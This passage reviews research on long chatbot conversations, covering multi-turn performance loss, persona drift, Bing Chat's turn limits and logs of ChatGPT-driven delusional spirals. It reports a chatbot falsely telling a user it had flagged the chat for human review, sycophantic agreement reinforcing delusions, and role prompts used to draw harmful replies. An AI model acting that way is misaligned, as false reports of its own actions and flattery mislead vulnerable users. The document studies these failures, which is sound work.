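This is of the order of e × T², although the extra cost can never exceed T. If the learner recovered after every mistake, the cost would be only e × T. For an error rate of 0.1%, the difference looks like this:

| Steps | Expected bad steps with immediate recovery | Expected bad steps with no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.3 |
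| 200 | 0.2 | 19 |

If a learner can't recover from its mistakes, a task four times as long has about 15 times as many bad steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives this bound for learning from an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. It also proves that, without further assumptions, no learning method can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if the learner can ask the expert what to do. In more favourable settings, the growth can be linear if the learner asks the expert about situations it has got itself into.

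Supervised fine-tuning is a form of imitation, so the argument partly applies to chatbots, especially those trained only on conversations that went well. But the analogy fails in several ways. A question can have many good answers, so a reply that differs from the example is not necessarily a mistake. Users can also correct the model, while a driver who goes off course on a racing track gets no such help. Reinforcement learning, as in STEER, can also teach a model to recover from mistakes. The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict how fast a real chatbot will get worse.

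The bound is also too optimistic in assuming a known error rate across all T steps of the expert's examples. Chat datasets with hardly any fiftieth replies are too sparse to estimate the error rate at turn 50, so a chatbot could do badly there even if all its earlier replies were good.

### Instructions revealed in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known experiment on multi-turn performance in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 instructions from existing single-turn tests into pieces. In one maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one message at a time.

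The other tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, describing tables and summarising documents. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had no pieces left, so the model could make several attempts. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, running each instruction ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

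The paper reports that average performance fell from 90% with the whole instruction to 65% with the split one, but its detailed results show lower scores. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model with whole instructions, averaged 78 out of 100 across the six tasks, and 47 with split instructions. The paper also reports an average relative drop of 39% over all models and tasks, which does match the detailed results. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction was split.

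To check whether the rewording caused the drop, Laban and colleagues gave the models all the pieces as a list in a single message. Scores stayed at 95% of the original level, so the drop came mainly from spreading the pieces over several turns.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's best runs on each instruction (the 90th percentile) scored 16% lower on average in split conversations, but the gap between its best and worst runs (the 10th percentile) more than doubled, to about 50 points. A gap of around 30 points remained even when randomness was set to its minimum for both the model and the simulated user.

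The transcripts suggest several causes. Models often answered before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with guesses and relied on those guesses in later replies. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. Their answers were long, and long answers tended to contain more assumptions.

The experiment tests the effect of splitting up information more than the effect of conversation length. In a smaller follow-up, Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse once an instruction was split in two, and splitting it further made little difference. If each extra turn did harm, the models should have done much worse with eight pieces than with two.

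The conversations were also short. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) repeated the maths part with five smaller models, and its conversations averaged about five turns and 1,000 to 1,900 tokens. That is less than 1% of a 200,000-token context window, so a model can get lost long before the window is full.

Laban and colleagues think their results probably understate the problem in real use, because the simulated user never goes off topic and eventually supplies every necessary fact. But real users often include several facts in one message, and can object when they notice a wrong guess.

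### The same test on newer models

The problem persists in models from 2026. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models on 627 instructions in the same six types of task. This table gives the average loss from splitting the instructions, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
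| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company. This suggests progress, but the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025. GPT-4o lost 28 points in Laban and colleagues' experiment and 19 in this experiment, so differences in method can matter more than the choice of model. Li and colleagues scored only the final reply. They also limited every reply to 1,000 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that normally reason at length.

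Grok 4.5 scored highest when it received the whole instructions at once, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell less when the instructions were split. Splitting them lowered scores most on tool calls and database queries and least on summaries.

### Mistakes left in the conversation

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of a model's own errors with a task that needs almost no skill. The prompt lists many common words, each with a number. At each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

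Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 more than half of its runs contained a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would take about 69 turns for half of the runs to contain one. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so a small, fixed risk adding up over turns explains only part of the failures.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and tested the models at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect at this task. Smaller models got worse even with an error-free history.

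Adding wrong answers to the history lowered the accuracy of every model that answered without reasoning first, including the largest. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing the history helped the other models, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

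Reasoning gave less protection in Laban and colleagues' experiment, where the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as the other models. One likely explanation is that a model can easily ignore a wrong total by working from the original numbers, but when a user reveals instructions in pieces, the model can mistake its own early guess for something the user asked for. The two reasoning models also wrote replies that were 33% longer on average, which left more room for such guesses.

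*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes long tasks in which models had to process each step and keep a written count. Inserting blocks of text into these tasks damaged the count far more than the work on each step. A model may therefore lose track of something it should have carried forward and still answer the latest message well.

Li and colleagues tested how a model's earlier replies affect its last one in the split-instruction conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, recovering about 15% of the average loss from splitting the instructions.

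The average change was small, but the effect varied widely by task and model. Removing the model's earlier replies raised scores on tool calls by 22 points but lowered them on code by 13, perhaps because earlier drafts were useful for code. It helped four of the five models but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score by about 15 points. Deleting all earlier replies is a poor general remedy because they contain work the model can build on as well as errors.

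In a further test, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. At least one replacement improved the result in 64% of them. Some of these improvements probably happened by chance, because each conversation had about six replies to replace and repeated runs did not always give the same result. Replacing a reply had almost the same effect no matter how far it was from the end.

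### Assigned roles over a hundred turns

Developers often use the system prompt to give a model a role, such as a patient tutor. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that models strayed from such roles within a few turns. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), that study attributed the change to "attention decay", with the model giving less and less weight to the system prompt. This explanation fits the behavior of early Llama 2 models, which had stopped following an opening instruction by turn 6.

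In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues point out that the 2024 design had two language models talk to each other, which made it hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of one model on the other. Their own experiments used fixed user messages in dialogues of more than 100 turns, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat.

Seven models, ranging from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played the roles of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. For comparison, each model also went through both kinds of dialogue without a role.

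Luz de Araujo and colleagues then cut each dialogue at ten points, from beginning to end, and asked the same test questions at each point. This design is well suited to measuring the effect of length because the questions stay the same while the conversation before them grows. The longest dialogues had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, and all fitted into the context window.

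As the conversations got longer, the models moved back towards their default behaviour rather than becoming erratic, and their answers became more like those they gave without a role. By the end, a program that searches for distinctive word patterns found 41% fewer differences between answers with and without a role.

This return made the models safer in one respect. Models playing a character were at first more willing to answer harmful requests than models without a role, but they refused more of them as the dialogue went on, until their refusal rate was close to the default. In the interviews, however, they also began to refuse more harmless questions.

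Ordinary requests weakened the roles faster than interview questions did, even after Luz de Araujo and colleagues controlled for the number of tokens. Interview questions keep prompting the model to answer in character, while a request for a recipe prompts the usual helpful answer. The subject of a conversation can therefore help preserve or weaken the effect of an early instruction.

Even models without a role got somewhat worse at following general instructions late in the dialogues made up of ordinary requests. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that frequent changes of subject may have distracted the models. These dialogues resemble the threads of people who never open a new chat, although the simulated users never responded to what the model wrote.

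Larger models kept to their roles better, but even Gemini 2.5 Flash changed measurably. Sinha and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models' personalities shifted more during a conversation. These findings can both be true if larger models follow system prompts better and also respond more to the person they are talking to.

Some measures of consistency can miss a change of role. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares checking each line against the original description with checking it against the model's other lines. Once a model has left its role, its new lines may agree with each other, so it can look consistent on the second check while no longer following the description.

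### Drift away from the default assistant

Models without an assigned role can change too. Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, measured this inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They recorded each model's internal activity, as long lists of numbers, while it answered questions as itself and in up to 275 roles. They then subtracted the average activity in the other roles from the average as the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its default character.

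Three other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the default in coding and writing conversations, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

The position of the model's next reply depended more on the content of the latest user message than on the turn number. That content explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Personal disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience tended to move it away from its default position, while practical questions tended to bring it back.

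In one example, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information. After several ordinary questions about investing, the model returned to its usual range and refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. So a model can recover from drift within a conversation. But in long conversations that keep returning to the same emotional subject, the user may never send the kind of message that brings the model back.

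Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models moved towards their default behaviour as conversations got longer, while Lu and colleagues found that they moved away from it. The content of the conversations can explain both results. Requests for recipes and travel plans call for an ordinary assistant, but emotional or philosophical messages call for a different kind of response.

A model can move away from its default character without becoming harmful, since it can play an angel as well as a demon. To test the connection with harm, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and an innocent question, followed by a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the default, the more often Qwen complied, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The conversations had only two turns and the roles were deliberately assigned, so the results don't show how often gradual drift causes harm.

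None of the three models was at the frontier, and none used reasoning. Newer models could drift less, or in different conversations.

### Separating turns, tokens and content

The experiments differ in what they change and what they keep the same:

| Experiment | Turns | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | 2 to 8 pieces | number of pieces | total information | a drop at two, little more after that |
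| Li and colleagues | a few | amount of filler in place of earlier replies | user messages and number of turns | no measurable difference |
| Sinha and colleagues | up to 100 | share of wrong answers in the history | number and format of turns | more errors led to further errors, except in reasoning models |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | 0 to over 100 | length of the dialogue | test questions | roles faded towards the default |
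| Lu and colleagues | up to 15 | subject | limit on turns | strong drift only with some subjects |

For the second row, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In 264 conversations, this raised the score by 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for a single "Acknowledged". The benefit therefore came from removing the content of the replies, and the amount of text made no measurable difference. But the conversations were short, and repeated filler may be easier to ignore than 100,000 tokens of real text.

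None of these designs varies the number of turns while keeping the amount of text constant, for example by presenting the same 14,000 tokens as five long exchanges or fifty short ones. In Sinha and colleagues' task, each turn added only a word and a number, so a hundred turns contained little text. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' dialogues, the amount of text grew with the number of turns, so a late decline could come from more turns, more text or the changes of subject.

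### Restating and rewriting the user's messages

An obvious remedy is to repeat what the user has already said. Laban and colleagues tried this on four of their tasks in two ways. In one, each new message also contained all the earlier pieces. In the other, the conversation went ahead as usual, and a final message restated everything:

| Format | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
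| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Earlier pieces repeated at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the pieces at every turn recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Restating everything at the end worked better, but a developer can't know which message will be the last.

Scores in the bottom row were 14 to 18 points lower than in the second row, even though the final message contained all the information in both cases. The model is unlikely to have lost track of the instructions, because it had just received them again. The earlier exchanges, including the model's own guesses, were still lowering its scores. A user with a clear task may therefore get better results by collecting the facts and starting a new chat than by repeating them in the old one.

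*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem in its title to a mismatch between what users express and what models understand, and argues that larger models alone will not solve it. It proposes placing a second model between the user and the assistant to rewrite ambiguous messages as explicit instructions, using guidelines drawn from earlier conversations. The paper reports a significant improvement with this method.

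### Training on longer conversations

Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained a model to handle instructions split across several messages. They first fine-tuned it on generated conversations in which the assistant waits for missing facts or asks for them, and answers only when it has them all. They then used two copies of the model. One received all the pieces of an instruction in a single message. The other received them over several turns and wrote its own replies along the way. Training brought the second copy's probabilities for each token of the final answer closer to the first copy's.

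This training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems split across several messages from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as its score before training when each problem came in one message. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the training recovered between 75% and 100% of the accuracy lost when problems were split. Four methods that relied on extra instructions or a separate check before answering achieved little, and some made the results worse.

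The models could evidently solve the problems but lacked practice at doing so over several turns. For this skill, the results support the idea that gaps in the training data caused the difficulty. They also fit the argument about compounding errors, because the model did better when it practiced continuing from its own replies. Llama 3.1 8B reached 71.7% accuracy when it wrote the intermediate replies itself during training, compared with only 60.0% when those replies were prewritten.

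However, the smallest model lost 7.6 points when it received all the pieces at once. The simulated user was cooperative and never changed the goal, although accuracy was similar in a preliminary test with false facts that the user later corrected. The conversations lasted about five turns, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts to turn 50.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models to keep a short running summary instead of relying on the full history. The training used only school maths problems split into pieces, but the models also improved on harder maths and on questions about long texts. They beat models trained on full histories even when both were given the full history in the test, so learning to summarise seems to have taught them to handle new information better. It is harder to tell which facts to keep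 in a personal conversation than in a maths problem, because a detail that seems minor at turn 10 may matter at turn 90.

Training can also help a model stay in a role. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* reports that reinforcement learning over whole dialogues kept models closer to their assigned characters, while models trained only on examples tended to drift.

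### Limiting drift inside the model

Lu and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no further training. They set a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and corrected the model's internal activity whenever it fell below that value:

new activity = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

In this formula, h is the current activity, v is the direction of the axis, h·v is the position along it and τ is the minimum position. If the position is above τ, the last term is zero and h stays the same. Otherwise, the correction raises the position to τ. The correction had to be applied in several of the model's layers at once.

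On prompts that used a role to obtain harmful answers, the limit reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the overall score on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues also replayed conversations in which a model had reinforced a user's delusions or encouraged isolation. With the limit in place, the replies were more careful and suggested contact with other people. The replays used the original user messages, so they don't show how a person would have reacted to the new replies. The method could also interfere when a user wants the model to play a character, because it keeps the model close to its default.

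## Documented breakdowns in very long sessions

Most of those experiments end within about a hundred turns. Some real conversations that ended badly ran to thousands of messages, and a few left records that show their length. These records are the best public evidence of what chatbots do that late in a conversation. But nearly all come from people who complained, sued or spoke to a journalist, which makes it hard to tell whether length caused the trouble.

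### Bing Chat's turn limits

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine. Kevin Roose of the New York Times talked to it for two hours and published some disturbing replies, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft tells us why its Bing chatbot went off the rails*. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of posts to testers, Microsoft acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its intended tone.

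Microsoft suspected that very long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering. Microsoft also noticed that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages, though the company said this took a lot of prompting. Only the confusion depends directly on length, since a determined user might set a hostile tone in far fewer than 15 questions.

On 17 February, Microsoft limited sessions to five turns. It said that the vast majority of testers found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Fifty messages is 25 turns, and conversations at least that long were about three times as common in Microsoft's data as in the earlier power-law estimate for LMSYS-Chat-1M. Testers exploring what a new product could do may account for the difference.

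Many testers asked for longer chats, and Microsoft began to relax the limit within days. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* record the later steps:

| Date (2023) | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
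| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| before the end of March | 10, then 15 | 120, then 150 |
| by 31 March | 20 | 200 |
| June | 30 | 300 |

When Microsoft raised the limit to six, it said it had acted because of "a handful of cases" and that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions. Microsoft therefore learned of the problem only when the public used the product, even though 15 questions is short compared with the later cases.

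The five-turn limit kept users from encountering the fault by ending sessions before a fifteenth question, but it didn't fix the fault. By the end of March, sessions could again run past fifteen questions. Microsoft had said it was improving the model in the meantime, but it doesn't seem to have published a comparison of long sessions before and after those improvements.

In September 2023, Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin wrote that "Nobody hits 30" and that the limit mainly slowed down bots, according to Search Engine Roundtable. This seems to conflict with the February figure, when 1% of conversations had reached about 25 turns. The novelty may have worn off, or people may have got used to keeping their chats short after months of limits. He may also have been exaggerating.

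### The Brooks transcript

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. Over three weeks, that averages about 14 hours a day.

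A million English words is about 1.3 million tokens, or roughly 4,700 exchanges at LMSYS-Chat-1M's average length. The actual number of exchanges is probably lower, because ChatGPT's replies in 2025 tended to be longer than those of the 2023 models in that dataset.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the full transcript from Brooks and analysed it in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He ran classifiers, which are programs that label messages, on parts of it. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released these classifiers in March 2025 for research on emotional well-being. Zeff (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

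Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* quotes Adler as concluding that "the concerning signs were there" for anyone at OpenAI who used the company's own tools. Zeff says it is unclear whether OpenAI was running such classifiers on live conversations at the time.

The percentages are good evidence that ChatGPT hardly ever disagreed in the sampled messages, but weak evidence about the effect of length, because they don't compare early messages with late ones. If ChatGPT agreed just as often in the first hour, the problem did not require a long conversation. Knowing how often the same classifiers flag ordinary chats with GPT-4o, the model Brooks used, would also help.

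At the end of the transcript, ChatGPT also made false claims about its own abilities. Once Brooks realised that the discovery was false, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT said it would escalate it, and hours later told him that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted and that a human would review the conversation. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could do none of this. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, and one reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

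Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explained the spiral by pointing to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Adler told Nolan that such cases probably result from a mix of product design, the model's tendencies, how some people use chatbots and the support companies provide. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, put more weight on length. According to Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025), she said that chatbots in long conversations can struggle to recognise that they have wandered into absurd territory.

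The transcript doesn't show which of them is right. Brooks broke free with help from Google's Gemini, which presumably had no three-week history of agreeing with him. That fits the idea that ChatGPT kept agreeing because of its own earlier replies. But Gemini is also a different model, and might have been sceptical from the start. Putting the same question to GPT-4o in an empty chat would have been a better test.

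### OpenAI's statement and the measures that followed

In August 2025, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

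This statement deserves more weight than any single incident, because OpenAI can also examine the long conversations that went well. But OpenAI gave no failure rates and did not say how long a conversation must be before the safeguards weaken.

OpenAI also says in its statement that ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. A break might help someone who spends 14 hours a day on a chatbot and isn't sleeping. But if the user returns to the same thread the next morning, the model still receives the same history. OpenAI does not seem to have published any results for these reminders.

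Another measure switches models partway through a conversation. In a September 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system might send a sensitive message to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. The system decides message by message, and the switch is temporary. This should work best when a message is plainly alarming, but a belief that grows a little with every exchange may never produce a message that triggers the switch.

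Anthropic's published system prompts for Claude mention a reminder that the company can add to a user's message in a long conversation to help Claude keep following its instructions. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, restating the user's instructions recovered part of the lost performance, but those conversations had only a few turns. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a test of its reminder.

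OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) provides the clearest evidence of improvement. OpenAI tested its models on long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. In long conversations where the user asks for self-harm or suicide instructions, the updated GPT-5 was safer than earlier models, and its safety held up better as the conversations went on. The earlier models' safety must therefore have declined more with length on the same test, which supports the August statement.

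OpenAI also estimated that the update cut unsatisfactory replies in real use by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject, but did not break this down by conversation length. The long-conversation result doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use. OpenAI warns in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that error rates on its deliberately difficult tests are not representative of average traffic.

Results depend heavily on the choice of test. OpenAI later reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that further training had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The rate for suicide and self-harm can't have started above 67% if it rose by half, so this test must have been much harder than the one on which models had already passed 95%.

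It measured whether the model detected when earlier messages changed the meaning of a later request. A model could refuse every explicit request at turn 80 and still fail to detect that a harmless-looking question is dangerous because of something the user said at turn 10.

The same update introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. Without them, starting a new chat would remove the warning signs along with the harmful history, which is a weakness of any measure that works on one conversation at a time. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

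OpenAI ran these tests itself, and Adler, quoted in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, has cautioned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Outside tests also found that some newer models are safer. Transluce found large improvements in conversations of about ten turns. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test by researchers in New York and London in which a newer ChatGPT model and Claude slowed a simulated user's delusions, while Grok and Gemini encouraged them. However, no published study appears to have compared real users with and without break reminders, routing or inserted instructions.

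### Chat logs from 19 people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public analysis of conversations that went wrong. It uses the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and journalists referred others. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, at least 81% of the messages involved GPT-4o.

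The amount of material varies enormously from person to person:

| Per person | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 | 120 | 984 |
| Messages in total | 125 | 12,062 | 121,415 |
| Messages in the longest conversation | 125 | 1,054 | 5,067 |

Two of the 19 people supplied 48% of the messages. Ten had at least one conversation of more than 1,000 messages, but the median conversation had only 14, or about seven turns. In 12 of the 14 logs with more than one conversation, the longest conversation came in the first half of the person's history, so these people's conversations did not keep getting longer until a crisis.

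Moore and colleagues used a Gemini model to label every message for 28 kinds of content, such as romantic interest or claims that the chatbot is sentient. The model agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 78% of the 560 labels they checked. The researchers then tested whether each kind of content predicted how many messages remained, controlling for the message's position in the conversation.

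After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was over 50% longer. Moore and colleagues note that such messages could encourage heavy use or result from it. Someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot has a reason to keep writing whatever it says. The analysis also predicts conversation length from message content, so it doesn't show that replies became more delusional as conversations went on.

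The logs contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed users to help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. These rates combine early and late messages, so they can't confirm OpenAI's account that safeguards weaken as conversations get longer.

One participant asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into many new conversations and kept refining it. This method could get around any limit on conversation length. Adler recommends that chatbots encourage people to start new chats more often. For many users, this would clear away the agreement that builds up over a long chat, but it would do little for someone determined to bring it back.

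### How one delusional message leads to another

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to study who was influencing whom. A language model marked each message as endorsing a delusion or not. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time:

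influence after n turns = β × e^(−λn)

Here β is the initial strength and λ is the speed at which the influence fades. The influence is in log-odds, so a value of 1.09, for example, multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about three. They estimated β and λ separately for each direction of influence:

| Direction of influence | Initial strength (β) | Turns until half is gone | Average accumulated influence |
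|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users strongly influenced the chatbot's next reply, but this influence faded almost at once. The chatbot's earlier replies influenced its later ones more weakly but for longer, and this influence built up because the next delusional reply often came before the influence of the last had faded. This made the chatbot's consistency with itself the strongest influence overall. The model fitted the logs significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user.

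If every reply endorses a delusion, the influence on the next reply approaches a ceiling, and with the estimated λ of 0.27 it reaches 93% of that ceiling within ten replies. A spiral could therefore reach nearly full strength in a conversation short enough for many benchmarks to simulate, and the equation does not make turn 1,000 worse than turn 20. A long conversation would still give a spiral more chances to start and more time to do harm. But the model keeps β and λ constant, so it could not detect safeguards that weaken over hundreds of turns.

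Mehta and colleagues warn that influence in this sense means prediction, not proven causation. If a user keeps returning to a theory about telepathy, the chatbot's replies will resemble one another partly because the subject is the same. The labels are also imperfect, as most human raters disagreed with about a quarter of the language model's "delusional" labels for chatbot messages. But Sinha and colleagues' finding that wrong answers in a conversation's history can cause further wrong answers makes a causal reading more plausible.

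### What the model could still see

Compaction can hide much of a long transcript from the model. In *Why did Claude suddenly forget what had happened in a long chat?* (2026), the user EshAlora describes a thriller game with Claude of over six thousand messages. The app compacted the conversation at least six times. After one compaction, Claude didn't know what had happened a few scenes earlier and guessed wrong about one event. It explained that it had only a brief summary and its own notes, so the user had to retell the important events.

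The same gap affects the delusion logs. If its messages were as long on average as those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the longest conversation that Moore and colleagues studied would have about 720,000 tokens, but GPT-4o's context window holds only 128,000. Moore and colleagues also left out hidden messages, which users never see but which can influence replies.

Once a conversation fills the context window, the model's input stops growing. If the window was already full at message 2,000, a bad reply at message 4,000 can't be caused by a longer input, though it may be caused by what the software removed or summarised in between.

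### Why incident reports overstate the effect of length

Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, which was sensible for a study of how delusional conversations unfold. But this leaves no comparison group for the 19 people in the study, such as people who wrote 12,000 messages about a novel and showed no delusions.

Court cases also select for conversations that went badly wrong. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports that Michael Lines, who is suing OpenAI over weeks of exchanges that he says nearly ended his life, needed six months before he was ready to read his logs. The record is missing people who are never ready to read theirs, people who die without anyone looking at their chats, and people whose long conversations did them no harm.

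Vulnerable people may also talk longer. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which a chatbot reinforces a vulnerable user's beliefs while the user becomes more attached to it and more isolated from other people. Isolation leaves more time for the chatbot, so a long conversation can result from the user's illness as well as contribute to it.

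An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 1% of a million users are vulnerable, and that 20% of them have very long conversations, compared with 1% of everyone else. Suppose also that chatbots harm 5% of vulnerable users and nobody else, and that conversation length makes no difference at all:

| | Very long conversations | Only shorter ones |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 2,000 | 8,000 |
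| Other users | 9,900 | 980,100 |
| Users harmed | 100 | 400 |
| Share harmed | 0.84% | 0.04% |

People with very long conversations are 21 times as likely to come to harm as other users, even though the length doesn't cause the harm. News coverage could make the gap look even wider. If the news reported half of the harmed users with very long conversations but only one in twenty of the other harmed users, very long conversations would account for 71% of reported cases, compared with 20% of all cases.

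Bing Chat is the only one of these cases in which the company roughly indicated how many conversations were long. If 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, about 1,000 in every 100,000 were that long. Microsoft described the trouble as a handful of cases, so most long chats probably passed without a reported problem, though some users may have seen strange replies and not reported them.

Sycophancy could produce the same pattern without any decline in the model, because a chatbot that flatters its user equally at every turn could still lead that user further astray the longer they talk. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated conversations with users who updated their beliefs by the rules of probability. Catastrophic spirals became more common as the chatbot was made more sycophantic. Length can't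 explain the difference, since every conversation had 100 rounds.

Selection in which users came forward can't explain everything, because earlier models also became less safe as conversations got longer in OpenAI's October test. OpenAI picked conversations in which models were likely to fail, so the test shows that safeguards can weaken with length but not how often they do.

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It has the data to compare how ChatGPT replies to the same people early and late in their conversations. Comparing each person with themselves would remove the problem that vulnerable people talk longer, though their condition might also change during a conversation. To separate the effect of that change from the effect of conversation length, OpenAI could give the model the same late message with and without the earlier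 conversation.
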